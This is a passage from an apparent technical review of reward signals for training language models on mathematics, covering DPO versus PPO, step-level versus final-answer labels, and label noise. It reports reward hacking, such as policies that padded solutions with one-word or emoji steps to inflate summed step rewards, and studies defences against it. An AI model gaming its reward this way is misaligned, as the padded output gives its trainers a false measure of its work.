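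UltraFeedback gave the best reasoning score, a gain of 3.1 points, and its preferences came from a language model rather than people. The two largest datasets, with half a million pairs each, lowered the reasoning score slightly, so more pairs did not ensure a better result.

Of the 14 datasets in Ivison and colleagues' study, only PRM800K was included specifically for mathematics, and its labels record whether steps are correct. Training on it raised the reasoning score by 1.9 points, less than the 2.6 points from Chatbot Arena, which had about five times as many pairs. This is a rare comparison of correctness labels and ordinary preferences with the same model and algorithm, but the datasets also differ in their questions and answers. Half of the reasoning score comes from tasks other than mathematics, and differences below a point or two could be chance.

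### PPO, larger reward models and mathematics questions

Ivison and colleagues then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same preference pairs for both. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across all the abilities they tested, and 1.3 points higher on reasoning. Most of the reasoning advantage came from one dataset, Nectar, where PPO scored 51.2 and DPO 45.8. On the other four, PPO's average advantage in reasoning was about 0.3 points.

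A larger reward model improved results in mathematics but made little difference on the other tests. The starting model solved 46% of the GSM8K problems. Training it against a 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised this to 53%, and using a 70B reward model raised it to 58%.

Adding more data to the reward model's training did not help. When Ivison and colleagues mixed UltraFeedback with five other datasets, including PRM800K, the policy trained against the 70B reward model reached only 51.5%. The 13B reward model trained on the same mix also led to a worse policy, although it scored much higher on a standard test of reward models.

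Ivison and colleagues got the best GSM8K result by switching the policy's training questions to ones from the GSM8K training set. They scored its answers without using the known solutions. With these questions, both 70B reward models produced large gains, and the best policy solved 62% of the test problems. Only one of the two reward models was trained on the PRM800K pairs, so the gain didn't depend on those pairs.

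The new questions were less useful with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, and the policy did worse than when it was trained on UltraFeedback's own prompts. Ivison and colleagues think this reward model may generalize poorly to questions unlike its training data. Mixing mathematics and programming questions into a general set didn't consistently improve either skill.

Preference training also helped less when the starting model was stronger. Ivison and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and the table shows the reasoning scores. "Mixed prompts" are the UltraFeedback prompts plus mathematics and programming questions.

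| Training on UltraFeedback preferences | TÜLU 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 58.6 |
| DPO | 50.9 | 56.2 |
| PPO, reward model the same size as the policy | 52.0 | 57.0 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 53.9 | 60.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 53.1 | 40.6 |

With Llama 3, only the large reward model improved reasoning, and the mixed prompts led to a loss of 18 points. Programming and truthfulness scores were also lower in that run than with the same reward model on the original prompts, so the problem wasn't confined to mathematics.

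### New ability or more written reasoning?

Ivison and colleagues suggest an explanation for PPO's advantage in reasoning. On mathematics and reasoning problems, models trained with PPO were far more likely than those trained with DPO to write out their reasoning, even without an example to follow. This practice, called chain-of-thought reasoning, makes many problems easier for a language model. PPO may therefore have led the model to use an ability it already had.

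A reward model trained on preferences could encourage a language model to write out its reasoning steps, even if the reward model can't distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect. If raters tend to like answers that include these steps, the reward model will score such answers higher, and the language model will learn to write them. Some of its answers will then be correct where a quick guess would have been wrong.

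The earlier results are consistent with this explanation. The large models in Bai and colleagues' study improved only when they had no examples to follow. In OpenAI's exams, the prompt contained worked explanations and the model had to write its own before choosing an answer, so RLHF could add little in this respect. Mathematics scores didn't change overall.

More written reasoning is a less convincing explanation for the difference between reward models. With PPO, training against the 70B UltraFeedback reward model gave a GSM8K score 5 points higher than training against the 13B one, and the best run with GSM8K questions added another 4. The larger reward model might have led to more written reasoning, but it could also have been better at recognizing correct answers. Comparing accuracy again with every policy made to write out its reasoning would help separate these possibilities.

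### Pairs built from correctness

Results for DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions vary widely. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline in *Full-Step-DPO*, which proposes a rival method. They started with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on mathematics, and measured accuracy on a single greedily decoded answer per problem.

| Starting model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after DPO | MATH before | MATH after DPO |
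|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7% | 70.7% | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 78.5% | 62.3% | 32.6% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned | 86.4% | 87.3% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 88.3% | 27.3% | 53.9% | 20.0% |

Three of the four models got worse, and the one with the highest starting accuracy lost 61 points on GSM8K. A fall this large indicates that training damaged the model. DPO was also a baseline here, and researchers may tune baselines less carefully than their own method, so these results may not show the best that DPO can do.

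One reason for such failures is that the DPO loss depends only on how the two solutions' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose training makes the right solution ten times more likely and the wrong one ten times less likely. The ratio of their probabilities improves by a factor of 100. The ratio improves by the same factor, and the loss is the same, if both solutions become less likely, the right one by a factor of ten and the wrong one by a factor of a thousand. In that case, the policy has moved probability from both solutions to other text, which may be worse than either.

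Right and wrong solutions to a problem also share much of their text, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. Using DPO to train against the whole of kennel solution B lowers the probability of its two usable opening lines as well as the mistaken addition. Xu and colleagues describe this as a source of noise in training on whole solutions.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. In one of its experiments, the preferred answer was "No" and the rejected one was "Never", and training sharply raised the probability of "Yes". The effect also appeared in chat models trained to refuse unsafe requests. In most of the training pairs, both answers were refusals, and DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. These examples don't involve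 mathematics, but they show that training on pairs of similar answers can teach a model the opposite of what its developers intended.

### Keeping the right solution likely

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found a way around the problem in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on about 7,500 GSM8K questions. For each question the policy wrote 30 solutions, and an answer checker marked them right or wrong. The researchers then formed ten pairs of right and wrong solutions and trained on this loss:

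loss = DPO loss − α · log π(y_w|x) / length of y_w

The second term falls as the right solution, y_w, becomes more likely, so the policy can no longer get an equally low loss by making both solutions less likely. After each round, the updated policy generated new solutions for the next round. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with one greedily decoded answer per problem.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
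| None | 55.6% |
| Imitating the dataset's worked solutions | 63.5% |
| Imitating the right solutions from the pairs | 65.2% |
| Plain DPO on the pairs | 61.8% |
| Imitating the right solutions, then plain DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the extra term, one round | 73.1% |
| DPO with the extra term, four rounds | 81.6% |

With the same pairs, the extra term raised accuracy from 61.8% to 73.1%. Correct solutions became less likely during training under plain DPO, as expected from the argument about ratios, but more likely when the term was added.

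The wrong solutions also contributed to the gain. Training the model only to imitate right solutions made wrong ones more likely by nearly as much as right ones, whereas the combined loss made wrong ones less likely. This may explain why imitation alone produced a much smaller improvement.

New samples helped more than extra pairs from the old policy. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy only to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%. The gains shrank to half a point in the fourth round, perhaps because the questions never changed. Over all the rounds, accuracy also rose from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH and from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. *LegalDrill* (2026) cites this study and four others from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that repeated rounds of DPO can improve reasoning.

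The 26-point gain on GSM8K is similar to the gain of almost 23 points that Uesato and colleagues obtained for a policy that had seen only five worked examples. Both policies started with little training on the task, so they had more room to improve than the policies in most of the reward-model experiments.

The starting point may also explain part of the disagreement about plain DPO. Plain DPO raised the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' chat model by 6 points. But when they first trained the model to imitate correct solutions, plain DPO lowered its accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3%. Xu and colleagues' models had all been fine-tuned this way, on far more data. The studies also chose their final models differently. Pang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out questions to pick the best of several versions saved during training, which would have avoided the worst of a collapse, whereas Xu and colleagues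 trained for one pass through the data.

Xu and colleagues instead address the problem with a reward model that scores every step. The scores set how strongly each step counts in the DPO update. High-scoring steps count most in a correct solution, and low-scoring steps count most in an incorrect one. If the reward model works well on kennel solution B, the update will mostly penalize the addition rather than the two usable lines.

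They call this a process reward model, but they labelled the steps using only the final answer, as Uesato and colleagues did for their outcome reward model. The method raised accuracy for all four policies, by 1.0 to 3.7 points on GSM8K and 1.5 to 2.4 points on MATH. On GSM8K, the two weaker policies gained about 3.5 points and the two stronger ones gained between 1 and 1.5. Hou and colleagues also found smaller gains for stronger policies.

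### What preferences can show about correctness labels

Training on chat preferences has small effects on reasoning, but this is weak evidence that training on correctness labels wouldn't help. Most early RLHF studies had little mathematics in their training prompts, and raters were choosing helpful or harmless answers. An unchanged reasoning score after such training mainly shows that the model didn't lose much reasoning ability while learning those preferences.

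A reward model can learn something about correctness from human preferences. If raters prefer right answers more often than wrong ones, it will tend to score right answers higher, and training a language model to increase those scores can raise its accuracy. The gain from 46% to 62% on GSM8K therefore doesn't show what correctness labels add.

Preference experiments are more informative about the parts of training that don't depend on the type of label. A larger reward model and relevant questions could therefore also help with correctness labels. Hou and colleagues found that a larger reward model helped when many of the labels recorded correctness.

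The choice of loss can matter as much as the labels. Pang and colleagues gained 11 points by adding one term to the loss on the same pairs, while Ivison and colleagues' 14 datasets produced reasoning scores that spanned only 5 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and tests were different. Still, a bad result from plain DPO on correctness pairs is not good evidence that the labels are at fault. A fairer test would label the same solutions once for correctness and once for preference, then train otherwise identical reward models and policies on each set of labels.

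## Is it better to label each step than the final answer?

Step labels produce a reward model that is better at identifying correct solutions, at least on hard mathematics, but it is much less clear that they produce a better policy. The first direct comparison found nearly equal results, and several later training runs collapsed because the reward was the sum of the step scores. Step scores have worked better as a supplement to an answer checker.

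### Marking steps by hand

The best-known set of human step labels is OpenAI's PRM800K. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, and labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and reasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is technically valid but a poor idea. The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

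Labelling every step of a solution is expensive, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model scored highly. The reward model must be wrong about at least one step in such a solution, and the labels can correct that mistake. When they simulated this strategy with a model as the labeller, choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same performance.

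The process reward model learned from step labels only up to the first wrong step. For a correct solution, these labels give the same information as an outcome label, that every step is right. For a wrong solution, both kinds of label show that there is a mistake, but only step labels show where the first one is. In a ten-step solution, that location adds at most about 3.3 bits to the one bit for right or wrong.

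### Estimating step labels automatically

A cheaper method cuts a solution off after each step, has a language model finish it several times, and checks how often the final answer is right. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) generated eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the known answer.

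Suppose the policy makes an arithmetic slip on the kennel problem. The continuation counts below are made up.

| Step | Continuations that reach 147 | Automatic label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day | 7 of 8 | correct | correct |
| The Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 5 kg a day | 2 of 8 | correct | wrong |
| Together they eat 15 + 5 = 20 kg a day | 0 of 8 | wrong | wrong |
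| In a week they eat 20 × 7 = 140 kg | 0 of 8 | wrong | wrong |

The second step is wrong, but two of the continuations correct the 5 to a 6 and reach 147. The automatic method therefore labels that step as correct and places the first error one step later, at an addition that was done correctly.

Labelling a step correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds can cause errors in both directions. If a continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. A wrong step from which the model recovers 10% of the time therefore has a 57% chance of being labelled correct. On a hard problem, a correct step from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time has a 66% chance of being labelled wrong. Using the share of successful continuations as the label removes the cutoff, but the share still measures how well one particular model does from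 that point, not whether the step is valid.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues wanted the most reliable reward model they could get. They tested it only by best-of-N selection and did not train the model that wrote the solutions. For each of 500 MATH test problems, they sampled 1,860 solutions. The process reward model scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. They repeated the test with 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics.

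| Method of choosing | MATH | Recent exams |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

On MATH, the process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model grew as they had more solutions to choose from. However, the two models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as much data, and the process model's examples were selected because they were hard to judge.

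A second experiment removed this difference. Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model as a stand-in for human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with either step labels from the large model, a single label per solution from the same model, or ordinary final-answer labels. The models trained on step labels were best at selecting solutions at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200.

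The single labels from the large model also worked noticeably better than final-answer labels. So final-answer labels not only fail to locate mistakes but also mark solutions like kennel solution D as correct. Only the first weakness is unavoidable when each solution gets one label.

This is good evidence that step labels improve selection. But the small models learned from another reward model rather than from people, so the experiment may partly measure how best to copy a strong model's judgement.

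### A near tie after training the policy

Uesato and colleagues did train the policy, and the advantage of labeling each step disappeared. The policy got 12.9% of GSM8K problems wrong with a process reward model used for both training and selection, compared with 12.7% for an outcome reward model, a difference of about three problems. With selection alone, the process model did slightly better, with an error rate of 14.1% compared with 14.8%.

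Uesato and colleagues started the process model from the weights of the trained outcome model, so it learned from both outcome labels and step labels. It had step labels on only 1,560 solutions, a tiny fraction of the number that trained the outcome model, but this doesn't show that a step label is worth far more than an outcome label.

The tie may have occurred because the outcome reward model had apparently learned to judge the steps without being shown which were wrong. Its predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on.

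*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a reason why a judge trained only on final results can learn to evaluate steps, if it writes an assessment before giving a verdict. The assessment has to contain information about the steps if the final result is hard to guess at a glance, the judge usually gets it right, and the result depends closely on whether each step is valid. The argument weakens if the judge can use a shortcut, such as the look of the answer, or if wrong steps often lead to right answers.

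On grade-school problems, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues thought that an unusually large number of MATH solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which would make outcome labels a poorer substitute for step labels on that dataset. This could explain some of the disagreement between the two studies, although Lightman and colleagues also had a stronger base model and many more step labels.

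### Why summing step scores goes wrong

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the sum of the rewards in an episode. If every acceptable step earns a positive score, the policy can raise the sum by writing more steps.

Suppose a correct four-step solution scores 0.9 on every step, and a wrong one scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. Now suppose each solution gains ten harmless filler steps that also score 0.9, placed before the mistake in the wrong one. The table shows the overall score under several rules for combining the step scores.

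| Rule | Right | Right, padded | Wrong | Wrong, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the step scores are summed, the padded wrong solution scores three times as high as the short right one. Adding a reward for the correct answer may not fix this. Gao and colleagues added five points to the sum for a correct answer, which would raise the short right solution to 8.6, still below the padded wrong solution's 11.2.

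Averaging the step scores keeps a solution's score from growing without limit, but filler steps still make a mistake count for less. Multiplying them penalizes longer solutions, even correct ones. The minimum depends only on the worst step, so filler can't raise it.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step can lose points but never gain them. Delta drops the last step's score, then gives each remaining step its own score minus the next one's. When these differences are summed, the intermediate scores cancel and only the first step's score is left.

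Delta gives every solution in the table the same total, so it relies on an answer checker to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. What it changes is the credit for individual steps. PPO credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward, and under Delta this sum equals the step's own score. In the short wrong solution, the four steps get credits of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and adding more steps later doesn't change the credit for earlier ones.

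### What happened in training

Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) were among the first to test different rules for combining step scores, in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*. They trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, using PPO and a reward model trained on PRM800K. Using the maximum step score gave the best result on GSM8K, a relative improvement of 33%, while averages and minimums did badly. Every version of the process reward lowered accuracy on MATH. A reward model that gave one score per solution improved accuracy on MATH by about 18% in relative terms, but not on GSM8K.

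These results are hard to interpret. Relative gains can look large when accuracy is very low, and it was between 0.5% and 2.6% in the few runs for which Pan and colleagues report it as a number. The single-score model was also trained to predict whether a solution contained any wrong step, not whether its final answer was right, so both reward models depended on step labels. Taking the maximum barely penalizes mistakes, as the table shows, so its success on GSM8K probably didn't come from recognizing bad steps.

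Gao and colleagues ran a clearer test with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. They used automatic step labels and added each learned reward to an answer checker's output. The table shows accuracy on MATH with one greedily decoded answer per problem.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Answer checker | 30.6% |
| Checker and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Checker and summed step scores | 11.2% |
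| Checker and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Checker and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Checker and step scores with both | 31.4% |

Training on summed step scores made the policy worse within one pass through the data. The policy learned to write many tiny steps, some just a single word or an emoji, and one such answer received a total reward of 146. Normalizing the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the decline. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

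With Clip and Delta together, step scores beat the checker alone by 0.9 points. A difference that small on 5,000 test problems could be due to chance, but Gao and colleagues saw gains over the checker on nearly every measure for six Qwen models. Clip and Delta reliably prevent the collapse, but the gain in accuracy is small. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists both methods among the standard defences, along with penalties on the length of steps.

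The minimum has worked better with larger models. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that researchers often use the lowest step score to choose among solutions but the sum to train the policy. They publish one wrong solution with nine steps, in which the first three only plan the work. Their reward model, trained on PRM800K, gave the steps these scores:

0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32

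The sum from the first step to the last is 2.54, so training on it makes the opening plan more likely even though the solution is wrong. The policy can end up planning without ever solving the problem.

Cheng and colleagues instead give the worst step's score to every step up to and including that one, and give later steps no credit. In practice they use a smooth version that puts more weight on low scores. The first step's credit becomes −0.14, and the largest penalty, −0.32, falls on the fifth step, where the first mistake occurs. All nine steps become less likely, as they would with an answer checker, but the fifth step's likelihood falls the most.

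In experiments with three Qwen models, summing the step rewards made training collapse almost immediately. When the lowest step reward was used instead, training on a process reward alone roughly matched training with an answer checker and took only about 30% as many training steps. Mixing in known answers for a tenth of the problems produced the best model. Even with the minimum, some models learned to write a single reasoning step or none at all.

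### Comparing wrong answers with each other

A process reward model can also give a high score to a fluent solution that fails at the end. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses an answer checker to limit the effect of such scores. Its method, PROGRS, starts with the usual GRPO advantages, which are based on the checker's verdicts, and adds a process score to them. If a solution is wrong, PROGRS first subtracts the average process score of the wrong solutions in the group. Correct solutions keep their full scores.

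In one example, the policy assumed that four variables were equal and reached a wrong maximum by tidy reasoning. The solution's process score was 0.736, and wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643, so subtracting the average leaves a bonus of only 0.093. The bonuses for wrong solutions average zero, but the better ones still rank above the worse ones. This ranking provides a signal even when every solution in a group is wrong and the checker provides none. Training then makes the most plausible wrong solution more likely, which is useful only if that solution is closer to being right.

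With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and eight samples per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500. Training with the checker alone reached 68.4% with eight samples and 69.7% with sixteen. Without the subtraction, PROGRS reached 67.8%, so uncorrected process scores did not help. Subtracting a single average from all solutions, right and wrong, did even worse, reaching 63.8% with four samples per problem, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS.

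Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise. That would be true if the method subtracted a constant from every solution, but it subtracts it only from the wrong ones. This removes a push towards wrong answers in general, which changes the expected update. That change is a more natural explanation of why the method works.

The results with a 7B policy were less consistent. PROGRS scored 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for one checker-only run, but that checker-only run scored higher on the AMC 2023 competition problems, with 66% to PROGRS's 57%. Scoring the steps also takes extra computation, which the comparison by number of samples doesn't include.

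Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report the largest advantage for step rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K using GRPO and varied how much of the reward came from steps.

| Share of the reward from steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 49.3% |
| 0% (final answer only) | 53.8% |

This experiment used no reward model. A program compared each calculation with those in GSM8K's worked solutions and rewarded the policy according to the share that matched. The step-rewarded policy therefore had much more information than the other policy, and some of its 10-point lead may come from learning to reproduce worked solutions. Each result also comes from a single run.

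The policy trained only on steps wrote solutions that differed most in length from the worked ones, by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the policy trained on final answers. On a sample of 45 problems, the reasoning of the policy trained only on steps was valid 22% of the time, compared with 40% for the policy trained on final answers, although the paper's abstract claims the reverse.

### Could outcome labels be enough in principle?

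In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that under certain conditions outcome labels are nearly as informative as step labels. Their method is to find a function that gives every step a reward, such that the rewards in each solution add up to its known total. Similarly, one grocery receipt that lists the items but shows only the total isn't enough to work out the price of each item, but many such receipts with overlapping items can be.

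Let n be the number of labelled solutions, H the number of steps in each, and |R| the number of candidate reward functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here C measures coverage. For each step in each situation, we can divide how often the new policy takes that step by how often the policy that produced the data took it. C is the largest of these ratios.

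The theorem assumes that the data come from a fixed policy, that the true reward is a sum of step rewards, and that one of the candidate functions is exactly right. It also ignores powers of H, the number of steps. By this bound, the number of solutions needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of H, so outcome labels could be "nearly as good" in this sense and still require far more solutions in practice.

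Such a factor arises, for example, when a solution's chance of success is the average quality of its 20 steps. Improving one step then changes the final result only a twentieth as much as it changes that step's label. Detecting an effect one twentieth the size takes about 400 times as many examples. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a similar case to study the limits of outcome-based learning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller advantage under different assumptions, with step labels requiring about 6.7 times fewer examples for a 20-step solution and 21.7 times fewer for a 100-step solution. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which allows differences of this size.

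Coverage is a more serious difficulty for language models. In the grocery example, the same items have to appear on many receipts. But a language model's situation at any point is the entire text so far, and two solutions rarely have the same text for long. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing DPO, that covering the steps then amounts to covering whole solutions. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to write the full solution. C is then about a million too, which makes the guarantee too weak to be of much use.

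Most of the training in these experiments also uses fresh samples from the changing policy, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to this setting. Outcome labels are again enough under suitable coverage, but some problems only two steps long need exponentially more samples with outcome labels than with step rewards. The paper also shows that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the policy may never collect the data that would correct the reward model's mistakes.

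Jia and colleagues also prove that if automatic step labels reward each step by its success rate, a bad policy can look best. Rewarding the change in success rate cannot cause this, provided the estimates are accurate. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time. A correct solution takes an unusual route, and the success rates after its three steps are 0.1, 0.1 and 1. A wrong solution looks promising until its last step, with rates of 0.7, 0.7 and 0. Adding up the rates gives the wrong solution the higher score, 1.4 against 1.2. Adding up the changes, starting from 0.5, gives the correct solution the higher score: −0.4 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.5, against 0.2 + 0 − 0.7 = −0.5.

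The step-by-step changes in success rate always add up to the final result minus the starting success rate, so over a whole solution they contain no information beyond the final-answer label. They can still speed up learning by showing which steps raised or lowered the chance of success. But they can't penalize a lucky solution like kennel solution D, because its total is as high as any correct solution's. Penalizing it requires labels on whether the steps themselves are valid.

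## How much do wrong labels cost?

Random label errors do little harm if they are drawn afresh each time the policy sees a problem. The harm is much greater if the same error recurs every time, or if the errors follow a pattern the policy can learn. The share of wrong labels alone therefore predicts the harm poorly. The harm also depends on whether the policy is trained directly on the labels or on scores from a reward model, which can average out some of the errors.

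### Four kinds of label error

The table sorts label errors by their effect, with examples from the kennel problem, whose answer is 147.

| Error | Example | Can the policy learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer marked right (false positive) | A judge accepts 56 because the solution looks tidy | Yes, if the judge responds to style or set phrases |
| Right answer marked wrong (false negative) | A program rejects "one hundred and forty-seven" | Yes, but mostly it learns to avoid the rejected format |
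| Right answer reached by bad reasoning | Solution D | Yes, if the same shortcut works on many problems |
| Erroneous reference solution | The answer key says 126, having counted six days | It can learn the wrong answer to that problem, and a general mistake if the key repeats one |

The first two kinds can also be random, for example when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button. But the errors of automatic judges often have a pattern. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for language-model judges when a solution merely opens with a statement that it will go step by step. They also cite a dataset in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were right.

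If a solution reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, labeling it correct is an error only if the label is meant to cover the reasoning. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, labeling such solutions incorrect produced a better reward model.

A wrong reference answer causes both of the first two errors, since it rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong one. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such a label "active" if the policy ever writes that wrong answer, in which case training rewards the mistake. If the policy never writes it, the label is "inactive" and every answer to the problem earns zero.

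### Random errors in the reward

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. The reward was the share of tests passed, minus a small penalty if the answer contained no code block. In the main series of runs, they inverted every test result for randomly chosen groups of answers, choosing again each time a problem came up in training. They then scored the policy on 90 other problems without inverting any test results.

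Training without noise raised the score from 48.7 to 89.0 points out of 100. With 5% to 20% of groups inverted, the average score was within a point of 89.0. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% noise and 2.0 points lower at 30%, and it dropped substantially at 40% and above. The true losses could be larger than these averages suggest, because the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The noise also did not change the penalty for missing code, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format. On GPQA, the score was 60.0% without noise and 60.3% with 30% noise, with one run per setting.

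Occasionally inverting whole groups does so little harm in GRPO because it weakens the average training signal without reversing it. On the kennel problem, a correct checker gives A and D an advantage of +1 and B and C an advantage of −1. Inverting the group reverses all four signs. If this happens 20% of the time, A's average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is smaller than 1 but still positive.

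Errors on single answers have a different effect. If the checker wrongly rejects A but judges the other three correctly, D's advantage rises to +1.73 and A's falls to −0.58, the same as for the wrong answers B and C. Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns of error, all at a rate of 10%, and the table shows the final scores.

| What each error inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 88.4 | 88.4 |
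| All results for a group of answers | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test, for the whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All tests, for one answer | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| One test, for one answer | 85.2 | 86.4 |

For both models, label errors shared by the group did less damage than label errors on single answers. Most rows are based on only one or two runs, so their exact order is uncertain.

### Slower learning or a lower ceiling?

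In Rad and colleagues' model, random errors slow learning but don't lower final performance. If the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers differ by 0.5 instead of 1, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

False negatives also slow learning late in training. Rad and colleagues show that without false negatives, the policy's remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. With any false negatives, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times as many. A run with a fixed number of steps can therefore finish with lower accuracy, even if more training would have closed the gap.

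Errors with a pattern can lower the highest score that training reaches. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30B judge, the policy finished at 86.9 points. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 70.4 early in training and then fell to 65.2, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was right less often when it predicted a pass. Each setup was run only once, and each judge scored a different policy's answers, so the results don't show exactly which errors caused the decline.

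Cai and colleagues simulated a checker whose errors depended on the answer's format. It accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% in riskier ones, such as those without the required box. It always gave the same verdict on the same answer. Training with ordinary GRPO on these verdicts lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the simple theory, because the checker still accepted right answers more often than wrong ones in every format, and the calculations for both fixed and random errors predict an improvement in that case.

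### Errors in the answer key

Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that earlier researchers overestimated how well training withstands wrong answer keys. In one of the best-known earlier results, from Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a model trained entirely on "incorrect" answers scored within 5 points on MATH-500 of a model trained on correct answers.

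Zhu and Kang checked those incorrect answers, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written. They used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, compared each answer marked wrong with the list, had GPT-5 check for equivalent expressions, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data because the answers marked wrong were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the program had failed to match two forms of the same answer.

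They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. With every reference answer wrong, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean answers, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. It did about as well when rewarded for putting any answer in a box. With 10% of the reference answers wrong, it scored 1.5 points lower on average than with clean answers. Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement after three passes through the data, so in these runs the errors seem to have lowered the final result and not just delayed it.

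The policy received 149% more reward on average from the wrong key than from the right one, because it already tended to write the wrong key's answers. Suppose the key gives 56 for the kennel problem. Then only solution B gets a reward, and its advantage is +1.73, while the correct solution A gets −0.58. The condition that the judge accept right answers more often than wrong ones fails completely on this problem, even if it holds on average over the dataset.

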